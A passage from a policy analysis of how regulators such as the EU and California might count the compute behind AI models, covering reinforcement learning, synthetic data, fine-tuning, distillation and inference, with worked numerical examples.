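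The widest rule would count all the compute a developer used to make the model, including failed runs, except the compute used to produce open models and data that already existed. Its supporters see the Forum's exclusions as loopholes that would let a developer deliberately leave out large parts of its work. They would accept reasonable estimates but want them itemised, so that a regulator could see how much compute went into each activity.

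The Commission, its advisers and the Forum all count an operation as one operation whether the chips perform it with 8-bit, 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The number format still matters in the hardware method, because a chip typically does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. An inspector who applied the 16-bit peak speed to an 8-bit run would halve the total.

### Practice attempts

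Reinforcement learning uses compute twice, first when the model attempts a task with its parameters fixed, and again when the developer adjusts those parameters based on the attempt's score. If the attempts use more compute than the adjustments, a rule that counts only the adjustments will miss most of the total.

AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, a ratio of about 540 to 1. Counting only the parameter updates would therefore have included about 0.2% of the total compute.

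Erben and colleagues would include all of it because the inputs depended on the model's current state. The positions in those games reflected how well the system played at the time, so they would have been much less useful for training a different system.

For a language model that writes out its attempts without a search at every step, the ratio follows from the first formula. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, the attempts make up a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. Developers often discard attempts, which quickly raises that share. A developer who generates nine tokens for every token used in training uses three times as much compute on attempts as on updates.

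The Commission doesn't mention these attempts, but its general rule covers them because they contribute to the model's capabilities. They also resemble unpublished synthetic data, whose compute the Commission explicitly counts. Under the Forum's principles, a developer could argue for either counting or excluding them.

There is also a practical reason to include them. Developers may run attempts and updates on the same chips, perhaps with 8-bit numbers for the attempts and 16-bit numbers for the updates, and chip records don't show which operations belonged to which. To separate the two, a developer might need to give each its own machines and accept some delay in passing data between them. For such cases, Erben and colleagues suggest applying the peak speed of the smaller number format to everything, which may overstate the total but avoids the need to separate the two.

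### Data made in-house, and models that give marks

One small step of training can involve many separate jobs, as in the preference training of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. According to the details they published, the developers collected prompts and had both their own model and a pool of outside models answer them. Another capable model graded the answers, and the developers paired better ones with worse ones. Before training on the pairs, they also had to calculate how likely an earlier copy of their own model was to give each answer.

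Erben and colleagues sort these products by whether another developer could use them. The prompts, answers, grades and pairs could help train almost any model, so the total excludes the compute used to produce them. The probabilities from the earlier copy are useful only for this model, so the total includes the compute used to calculate them, which adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6. With 150 million tokens and 405 billion parameters, the total is 8 × (1.5 × 10^8) × (4.05 × 10^11), or about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the underlying model had taken about 80,000 times as much. The model's average score across a set of tests rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

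If the developer kept the answers private, the Commission would count the compute used to generate them, including the ones the developer rejected. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 goes into the total because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10.

This rule works well when the developer runs the generating model itself. It is much harder to apply when the answers come from another company's closed model, because the buyer doesn't know how many operations each answer took. UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and run with an undisclosed amount of compute. Erben and colleagues also worry about treating two companies differently because one made its data and the other bought it.

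The choice between these rules can noticeably change the training total when a developer generates a lot of data. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pre-training budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. Erben and colleagues would exclude all of that compute because a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models. They acknowledge that their recommendation is in tension with recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

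The Commission's approach follows the Act more closely and better captures what made the model capable, but its guidelines contain no method for dividing the computation used to produce a dataset among several models. A developer who trains five models on the same private data would presumably count all of that computation five times. The Commission also exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer near a threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

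Some generated material barely resembles a dataset. Epoch AI cites Kimi K2, whose developers used models to build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to sort, filter and rewrite text that people wrote. The Commission's general rule probably covers these activities, but its worked example about samples is little help in measuring their compute.

A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The Commission expressly excludes the compute used to train reward models. It has no matching exemption for running them, so the general rule seems to include that compute. Erben and colleagues reach the same result for a reward model that stays fixed while scoring, but would count the training of both models when two models train each other.

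Epoch AI thinks regulators are missing something important about reward models. It points to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where systems from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Harmonic achieved gold-medal scores. OpenAI's researchers credited their reward models and a "universal verifier". The exemption for reward-model training is hard to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, since training a better reward model plainly contributes to the capabilities of the model whose outputs it scores. The exemption does simplify the calculation, especially when one reward model serves many projects.

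### Runs that come to nothing

The Commission, its advisers and the Forum all leave out abandoned runs, for slightly different reasons. The Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from a discarded branch. Erben and colleagues regard such experiments as contributions to the field, much like the published research that every developer draws on. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons people learned from it, such as compute used for research that leads to a more efficient training technique.

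Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu wrote after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares, reports that most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final runs. Before the final run, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models they never release. If this is right, counting everything would more than double a typical company's figure.

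Most research compute is hard to assign to any one model. An experiment in January may shape five models released over the next two years, and a regulator would have to count its compute in full toward each model, divide it among them by some formula, or assign it all to one. Counting it in full inflates every total, and the other two methods are open to dispute. Research compute probably makes more sense as a measure of the company than as part of a model's training total.

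But some abandoned runs are much more closely connected to the finished model. Suppose a developer trains three versions to completion, at 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, and releases the best one. The Forum would exclude the two discarded versions, leaving a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's text is less clear. Picking the best of three finished models looks rather like generating 100 samples and keeping 10, and isn't quite a lesson learned by humans. If all 100 samples count because the developer needed them to find the good ones, all three models would count for the same reason, and the total would be 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

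A run can also fail and still leave something useful behind. If a developer goes back to a saved version from halfway through a failed run and continues from there, the compute up to that point counts under the Commission's rule on reusing existing parameters. The compute after it need not. So an inspector who finds a large abandoned run in the records should ask what happened to the parameters and to any text the model generated. (A failed model can also serve as a teacher for another one, and the Commission exempts the teacher's training.)

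### One project, four totals

The following project is invented, and amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP, so 10 in the table means 10^26 FLOP. The developer used 6 for pre-training, 0.5 for reinforcement learning updates and 1.5 for the attempts that went with them. It also used 2.5 for runs it abandoned entirely, 1 for generating private training data and 0.1 for safety training. The Forum's column is based on a narrow reading of the Forum's principles and includes only the operations that trained the final model.

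| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Count everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Abandoned runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Private data generation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safety training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 9.1 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 11.6 |

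The largest total is about 1.8 times the smallest, and only the count-everything rule puts the project above 10^26. It does so because it includes abandoned runs; without them, the total is 9.1 × 10^25. A broader reading of the Forum's principles would add the attempts, for a total of 8.1 × 10^25, or the attempts and the data, for 9.1 × 10^25. Both totals are below the threshold.

All four totals are far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the developer passed during pre-training. The American state laws set their threshold at 10^26. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. That clearly covers 6.6 × 10^25 of the ledger, or 8.1 × 10^25 if "reinforcement learning" includes the attempts. The project falls below the threshold on either reading, but a few more months of reinforcement learning could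 push it over, so the developer would be unwise to rely on staying below it.

Permitted errors make the totals even less precise. Under the Commission's 30% margin, a developer whose true total was 9.1 could report anything between 7 and 13 if the figure was its honest best estimate. Erben and colleagues propose a 20% allowance that has a similar effect. Reinforcement learning attempts and safety training come to 1.6, just under 20% of their total of 8.1, so a developer could certify them as minor and declare 6.5 unless the regulator asked for more.

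The ledger also assumes no recomputation. If the developer had redone the whole forward pass throughout pre-training, chip records would show 8 for that line instead of 6. The Commission and the Forum would subtract the difference, while a rule that counted everything would include it, bringing the total to 13.6. A regulator would probably gain little from including it, because recomputation adds nothing to the model and a developer with more memory could avoid it.

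### Should safety training be exempt?

A developer near a threshold might drop useful work because its compute counts toward the training total, and safety training is the most worrying example. Legislators surely don't want that, and exempting safety training seems an easy way to prevent it.

In the ledger, however, safety training is 0.1 out of a total of up to 11.6, or less than 1%. Exempting it would change the outcome only for a project whose total fell between 10 and 10.1. Few projects will fall in that range, and the developer of one that did could remove the same 0.1 by cutting pre-training by less than 2%, with hardly any effect on the model.

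The drawback of exempting safety work depends on how much other work a developer could label as safety. Erben and colleagues oppose an exemption largely because safety techniques are often hard to tell from techniques that add capability. For example, developers use preference training to make models follow people's wishes, which includes refusing harmful requests, but Tülu's average score on ordinary tests rose by three points after this training. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason about a safety policy can also improve its general reasoning.

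A developer who managed to classify all its reinforcement learning as safety work would exclude another 2 on top of the 0.1 of real safety training. The count-everything total would then fall from 11.6 to 9.5, below the threshold. That developer would exclude about twenty times as much compute as one who claimed the exemption only for real safety training, and a regulator would have to judge the purpose of each training job to tell the two apart.

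An exemption for testing avoids most of this difficulty. The Commission excludes purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses), as long as it doesn't enhance the model's capabilities. An inspector can check whether the results went into training without asking what anyone intended. If the developer later trains on the red team's transcripts, the work is no longer purely diagnostic. The Forum's principles also treat a safety filter trained separately from the chat model as a separate model, so its compute doesn't count toward the chat model's total.

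A regulator that adopts the count-everything approach has a stronger reason to exempt testing than one that follows the Commission, because its rule would otherwise add the compute from every extra safety test to the developer's total. Safety training is different because the clearly identifiable part uses too little compute to change a total much, and any amount large enough to matter would almost certainly include capability work.

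### When some operations buy more than others

A training total counts every operation equally. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's AI policy newsletter, argues that this is becoming a serious flaw. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so it hardly mattered how effective the remaining operations were. Developers have since put more compute into reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI thinks an operation spent there probably adds more capability than one spent on further pre-training.

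Its main example compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-high. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH test. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. It believes that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

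This comparison is suggestive but has weaknesses, some of which Epoch AI acknowledges. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and the compute figures are guesses by outsiders. o1 also takes longer to produce each answer, so some of the improvement comes from computation after training, which none of the four rulebooks includes in the training total.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer example because the developer has disclosed more about it and the scores come from the same model at different stages. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% at the start of reinforcement learning to 71% after 8,000 steps. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

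Neither example supports a fixed conversion rate between the two kinds of operation. If one operation of reinforcement learning were worth five of pre-training, the 2 in the ledger would become 10 and the Commission's total would rise from 9.1 to 17.1. But reasoning training needs a strong pre-trained model, so a developer could not skip pre-training and replace it with one-fifth as many operations of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also has the clearest signal on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics tests, so the rate would probably be lower for other abilities.

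Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace cannot last long, because if reasoning training starts at 10% of pre-training compute, a single tenfold increase makes the two equal, and after that it cannot keep growing faster than the company's total supply of chips. But by then, a threshold that legislators based on older models would correspond to considerably more ability than they had in mind.

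Epoch AI would still have regulators use total training compute as a first filter, alongside evaluations and perhaps rules for whole organisations. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute.

Its argument does weaken the case for allowances based purely on size. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as its pre-training, or about 17% of the two combined. Under the 20% allowance, a developer could have left it out of the detailed accounts as a minor activity. Erben and colleagues anticipated such cases, so they would let a regulator demand the figures for any technique it considers risky, but the regulator would first have to know that the developer was using that technique.

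## Whether to count compute behind other models a developer builds on

Developers can usually build on an existing model, either by training it further or by training a smaller model to imitate it. In both cases the new model inherits ability from earlier training, so a run of 10^23 FLOP can produce a model that gets most of its ability from a run of 10^25 FLOP or more. Regulators have to decide whether to count the earlier computation in the new model's total, and who is responsible for the new model when one company did the large run and another did the small one.

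### Fine-tuning another company's model

Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The compute a developer uses to fine-tune someone else's model is therefore a very poor measure of how capable the model is, though it is a fair measure of how much work the developer did on it.

If the total included the original training, every customised version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, would exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even one that a hobbyist adjusted over a weekend. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified Llama models (most of them presumably smaller) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

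The European Commission avoids this by comparing the size of the modification with the size of the original. Under its guidelines, an outside company becomes the provider of a modified model, with a provider's legal duties, only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost nearly 9 million dollars at Heim and Koessler's rate. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes such cases as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

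A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification and the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too, and the new provider also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

Many developers don't publish their training compute, which passes some legal risk to customers who fine-tune their models. If a fine-tuner can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the Commission substitutes the legal threshold, so the limit becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. This can be much stricter than the ordinary rule. If the original model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, while one that can't find out or estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10^22, an eightieth as much.

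The one-third rule applies only to outsiders. When the original provider trains its model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the compute adds to its running total. (If customers fine-tune a model through the provider's servers, control of the parameters may determine who counts as the modifier.)

This difference leaves a gap just under the systemic-risk threshold. A provider that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 has used 1.1 × 10^25 in total and must notify the Commission. If another company adds the same 2 × 10^24, it has used 22% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider, and the original provider's own model is still below 10^25. The gap affects only original models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission could still find that a particular modification was significant. Successive modifications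 are harder to catch, because three unrelated companies could each add 30% of the original compute, nearly doubling the total, without any becoming a provider.

California's SB 53 has no separate test for companies that fine-tune another developer's model. Its compute total includes later fine-tuning, so a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and improves it with another 1.5 × 10^25 passes the 10^26 threshold. But as worded, the act's duties apply only to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company that fine-tunes another developer's 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model with a hundredth as much compute has arguably made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

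SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a separate test for fine-tuning. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model. Lighter fine-tuning would have produced only a "covered model derivative", a class that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. On their reading, fine-tuning a model that was not covered would not have counted, even if the combined compute passed 10^26 operations.

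Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They use a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, and they treat a 2% reduction in loss as the smallest improvement a researcher could reliably detect. That reduction requires 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144), which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the Commission's threshold of one third corresponds to a reduction of about 4%.

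But the formula describes more general training, and companies mostly fine-tune for narrower purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge possible exceptions, citing UL2R, a technique that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1% of pre-training compute. A threshold of 15% or one third would miss it.

The tests can give different results for the same project. For example, a company might spend about $25 million using 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a model that another developer trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

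| Rule or proposal | Line for the company's own compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | 4 × 10^25 | Not a provider |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Not a frontier developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10^25, and $10 million | Developer of a covered model |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 1.8 × 10^25 | Fine-tuning counts, for a total of 1.55 × 10^26 |

### Learning from a teacher

In distillation, a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model and can gain abilities from it without copying its parameters. Developers often train the student on the scores the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the single token it outputs. Epoch AI divides the compute involved into training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce outputs.

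An invented example shows how different these amounts can be. Training a teacher with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 40 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens then takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher over those same 5 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times as much as training the student, because the teacher is ten times larger and a forward pass takes a third of the compute of training on the same tokens.

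The European Commission expressly exempts the teacher's training, but its rule on synthetic data would count the 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to produce the teacher's outputs if those outputs stay private. Erben and colleagues would treat a teacher like a reward model, counting its training only if it and the student improve each other. This test could be hard to apply to models such as Llama 4, whose small and medium versions Meta distilled from a larger model, Behemoth. Epoch AI notes that Meta "codistilled" one of them, Maverick, meaning that it trained teacher and student together. A regulator following Erben and colleagues would have to find out whether Behemoth also learned from Maverick.

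Researchers have reported very different compute savings from distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing models can cut training compute up to tenfold, partly because some students are about a tenth the size of their teachers. But a student that small may be weaker than its teacher, and a small model trained without a teacher also takes little compute to train.

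A fairer comparison is with a model that performs equally well but was trained without a teacher. The paper plots one such comparison for language models, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Its better evidence for a tenfold reduction comes from reinforcement learning agents, one of which needed 9.58 times fewer steps to match an agent trained from scratch.

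Pistillo and Villalobos also describe how a developer could exploit an exemption for teacher models by training one above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student model that falls below the threshold. This would achieve little under SB 53, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training a large enough model, whether or not it releases the model.

The answer is less certain in the EU, where duties generally begin when a provider places a model on the market. The Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it supplies to others, which might cover such a teacher model. But the AI Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before release, and a company would surely claim that exclusion for its teacher.

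### DeepSeek-V3 and its 6 million dollars

DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had direct development costs of less than 6 million dollars. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call this count "myopic" and would instead count everything a developer spends on making a model. They point out that the figure leaves out the training of R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek had distilled into V3, and conclude that V3's real cost was much greater.

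Their principle is sound, but R1's training probably adds less than they suggest. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, so the reported figure already includes the most expensive stage of R1's training. If R1's extra training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, as Epoch AI reports for the sister model R1-Zero, including it would add roughly a million dollars. Earlier experiments and abandoned runs could easily add more.

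The case is also hard to settle under the European Commission's approach. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which seems to bring R1's reinforcement learning into V3's total. Yet it exempts the training of a distillation teacher "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The exemption appears to take precedence because it explicitly covers this situation, but a provider could then leave a compute-intensive stage of training out of its total by transferring the results through distillation.

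### Paying for another model's answers

A developer without its own teacher model can buy outputs from another company's model to train on. Microsoft, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate training data for phi-4. The buyer's compute total includes training on the purchased text. It excludes the compute used to generate that text, which the seller seldom discloses, and the much larger amount used to train the seller's model.

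Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute for purchased answers from the market price of computing. Suppose a developer pays 100,000 dollars for 10 billion tokens. At 2 dollars per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier, that buys at most about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the true figure is lower because the price includes the seller's profit. This is less than 1% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so a rough estimate is good enough. The estimate does not measure how much of the seller's earlier training the tokens carry over to the new model.

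They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which could trigger regulation. Data from a model is cheap but takes a lot of computation, while data from people is expensive and takes almost none, so a developer that avoids one threshold may come closer to the other. Invoices are also easier to audit than another company's records of chip use.

Under this approach, a developer's total depends heavily on whether it owns the teacher model. A developer that trains its own teacher would count all of that training, while one that rents access would count only what it bought. In the earlier example, the student's total would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP if its developer owned the teacher and 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it rented access, even though the two students could be identical.

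### Starting from an open model

Some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. A developer that builds on one of these open models pays nothing for it, and its own total includes only the compute it adds. Casper and colleagues want to count nearly everything else, but they would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others.

One practical argument against counting the compute behind open resources is that researchers often can't trace how those resources were made or how much compute they took. This is true of many datasets and obscure models, but less so of the largest open models, which matter most for a high threshold. Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to estimate its training compute within a few percent.

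They also argue that an open model is already available to everyone, so it sets a baseline that any developer can reach without effort. A rule that excludes the compute behind that model measures only what each developer adds, which makes sense if the aim is to identify who is creating new risk. It makes less sense if a small addition makes a harmless model dangerous. Casper and colleagues recognise that modest further work on a highly capable model can change it substantially, and they mention SB 1047's fine-tuning test as one possible response without recommending it.

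The exemption creates a loophole. A developer could pre-train a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, publish it, and then train it further with another 3 × 10^25. Its official total would be 3 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count an open resource if the same developer released it recently, for example within the six months before work on the new model began.

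A six-month wait is probably long enough to deter a leading company. At fourfold growth a year, the compute behind the largest models doubles in that time, and competitors could use the published base model while its owner waited. A company further behind might accept those disadvantages, particularly if it meant to publish the model anyway.

The definition of a developer matters at least as much as the waiting period. Casper and colleagues treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so partners can't split a project by having one publish a base model and the other finish it. Two companies without a contract could still do this if each had a good idea of the other's plans. Regulators would also need to decide when work on a new model begins, because a developer could shorten its wait by labeling the early months of work as research.

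### Counting a teacher many times, or never

Suppose the teacher in the earlier example trains ten students. If a regulator adds all of the teacher's training compute to each student's total, it counts the same 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP ten times. If it adds none and the teacher stays unreleased, that compute may not appear in any model's total.

If ten models build on the same training run, counting that run ten times would be wrong in a treaty that caps a country's total training compute (counting one chip for two holders raises a similar problem). The repetition does less harm when a threshold applies to one model at a time, because such a threshold measures the compute behind each model, and one run can contribute to all ten. The stronger objection is that a student model may inherit very little from its teacher. Under full counting, a tiny model for a phone would have almost the same compute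 total as the teacher it learned from.

Dividing the teacher model's training compute among its students looks like a fair compromise. The table applies several counting methods to one student model, using the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| What counts towards the student | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 1.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus running the teacher | 5.2 × 10^24 | No |
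| Plus an equal share of the teacher's training, with eight students | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |
| Plus an equal share, with four students | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Plus all the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

Dividing a teacher model's training compute equally among its students rewards a developer for making more students. With seven students, each is just above the threshold, but an eighth brings them all below it, even if nobody wants the eighth. A student's total also changes after it is made. The first student is assigned all of the teacher's training compute until there is a second, so a model could start out with systemic-risk duties and lose them because its developer later made more students.

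Allocating the teacher's training compute in proportion to use is no better. If the student's 5 trillion tokens are 1% of all the tokens the teacher ever produces, the student's share is 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This method would count far less compute toward the student if the teacher also served the public than if it were used only to train students, although the student may learn exactly the same things in both cases.

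Ideally, the share would depend on how much ability the student gained, but Erben and colleagues doubt that anyone can work this out. It is extremely hard to tell how much a teacher's training compute improved the data it produced. Even if a developer could show how much the data raised a student's test scores, there is no reliable way to convert that gain into operations.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a rough substitute: dividing the threshold by the estimated saving whenever a developer reuses a model. With their tenfold estimate, the EU threshold becomes 10^24, and the student in the example exceeds it with its own training compute alone. With the 2.5-fold saving from the comparison of language models, the threshold becomes 4 × 10^24, and the student falls well below it. Whether the student exceeds the threshold therefore depends on an estimate that varies by a factor of four between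 experiments.

Their other proposal, which needs no such number, would apply the same rules to a student whenever its teacher exceeds the threshold, however little compute the student itself used. This would stop a developer from avoiding duties by hiding a large teacher, and a regulator would only need to know which teacher the developer used. But it would also cover students small enough to run on a phone, and perhaps companies that had bought a few thousand answers from a frontier model. Setting a minimum amount of teacher output would exclude the most trivial cases, but legislators would then have to justify another threshold.

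### Judging a modified model by what it does

A regulator could instead ignore the compute behind the original model and compare the modified model's behaviour with the original's. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The direct way is to test both models and compare their abilities or individual answers. The other way, which takes fewer resources, is to predict the change in behaviour from facts about the modification, such as its method, data and compute.

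Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that average scores don't show. Two models might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but miss entirely different questions, so that their results differ on 40. Comparing behaviour also leaves out changes that don't matter, such as new code that runs the same model faster.

When a regulator compares a modified model with the original, the choice of questions matters more than the method of comparison. If a company fine-tunes a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the model's answers to ordinary science and history questions may hardly change. The regulator would see the difference only by asking for something dangerous. It also couldn't make the comparison until the modification was finished, whereas a company can plan its compute in advance.

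A large difference between a fine-tuned model and the original suggests that the old safety assessment no longer applies. With distillation, the concern is instead a close similarity between a powerful teacher and a student with a small compute total, which suggests that the student has inherited abilities beyond what one would expect from its own training compute.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so they leave the choice of threshold to policymakers. They suggest experiments to test how well compute and other facts about a modification predict changes in behaviour. The Commission's one-third rule relies on compute predicting such changes, but the only support its guidelines give for the figure is the expectation that a modification of that size will change a model significantly.

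## Compute spent running models, including inside the developer

A developer can use more compute each time a model runs to get better results without changing the model. Fine-tuning and distillation at least produce new parameters that someone can compare with the old ones.

### How the same model does better with more running time

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers instead of 50, it uses about a thousand times as much compute. The extra tokens let it break the problem into steps, notice a mistake and try another route. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling. In parallel scaling, the model makes many separate attempts at the same problem, and a checking program or a majority vote picks the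 answer.

Copies of a model can also divide a job. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A developer can start as many agents as its chips allow, give each a piece of the work and let them pass results to one another. What the agents can do together then depends partly on the software that connects them.

Running a model, or inference, doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't add to the training total. The exception is the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which feed back into training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might regulate the running of models, compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

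How much repeated attempts help depends heavily on how good the model is. If a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts, and a checker can recognise a correct solution, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts needs about 220 attempts to do as well, and a model that never succeeds gains nothing from trying again. Without a checker, more attempts can make the result worse. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and the most common answer is chosen, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to win.

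Running a model longer also brings diminishing returns. Researchers had observed that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues built a mathematical model of reasoning that reproduces this pattern. If ten times the compute adds 8 percentage points of accuracy, adding 16 points takes a hundred times the original compute, and adding 24 takes a thousand times.

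### Trading training for running

Games provide the longest record of this trade-off. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which relied on hand-written rules and learned nothing, examined more than a hundred million positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which used trained networks to suggest moves and judge positions, played the more complex game of Go at a superhuman level while examining far fewer positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, still needed search because its network alone was much weaker, and it improved with both more training and more thinking time.

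For language models, the rate at which compute spent running the model can replace training compute is much less certain. Ansari writes that an ability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer compensates with repeated sampling or longer reasoning. He offers this as an illustration and cites no experiment for it.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues provide a firmer measurement of how quickly emissions from running a model catch up with those from training it. They reworked published figures for BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Training it, including manufacturing the hardware, emitted the equivalent of 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each answer emitted at least 368 milligrams. About 137 million answers would therefore match the training emissions, and a service giving a billion answers a day would get there in a little over three hours. The comparison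 covers emissions rather than ability, but it shows why a developer with many users cares so much about the cost of each answer.

The compute needed to run a model limits how far a developer can rely on extra running compute to avoid a training threshold. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, while training a 40-billion-parameter model on the same data takes 3.6 × 10^24, so only the larger model passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If the smaller model can match the larger one by making ten attempts at every question, it uses as much running compute as the larger model does in one attempt, and the developer saves nine-tenths of the training compute.

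If the small model needs a hundred attempts, each answer takes ten times as much compute as the large model's would. The extra compute then cancels out the training saving after 4.5 trillion tokens of finished answers, or 9 billion answers of 500 tokens each. A popular chatbot could produce that many in nine days. A group that wanted to solve a few hundred valuable problems, such as finding flaws in widely used software, would never come close to that number. Training a smaller model and running it many times is therefore most attractive for occasional, demanding work, which is also harder for outsiders to notice than a mass-market product.

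### Three quantities a regime might count

A regulator could count the compute spent running models per task, across a whole service, or by the number of copies running at once.

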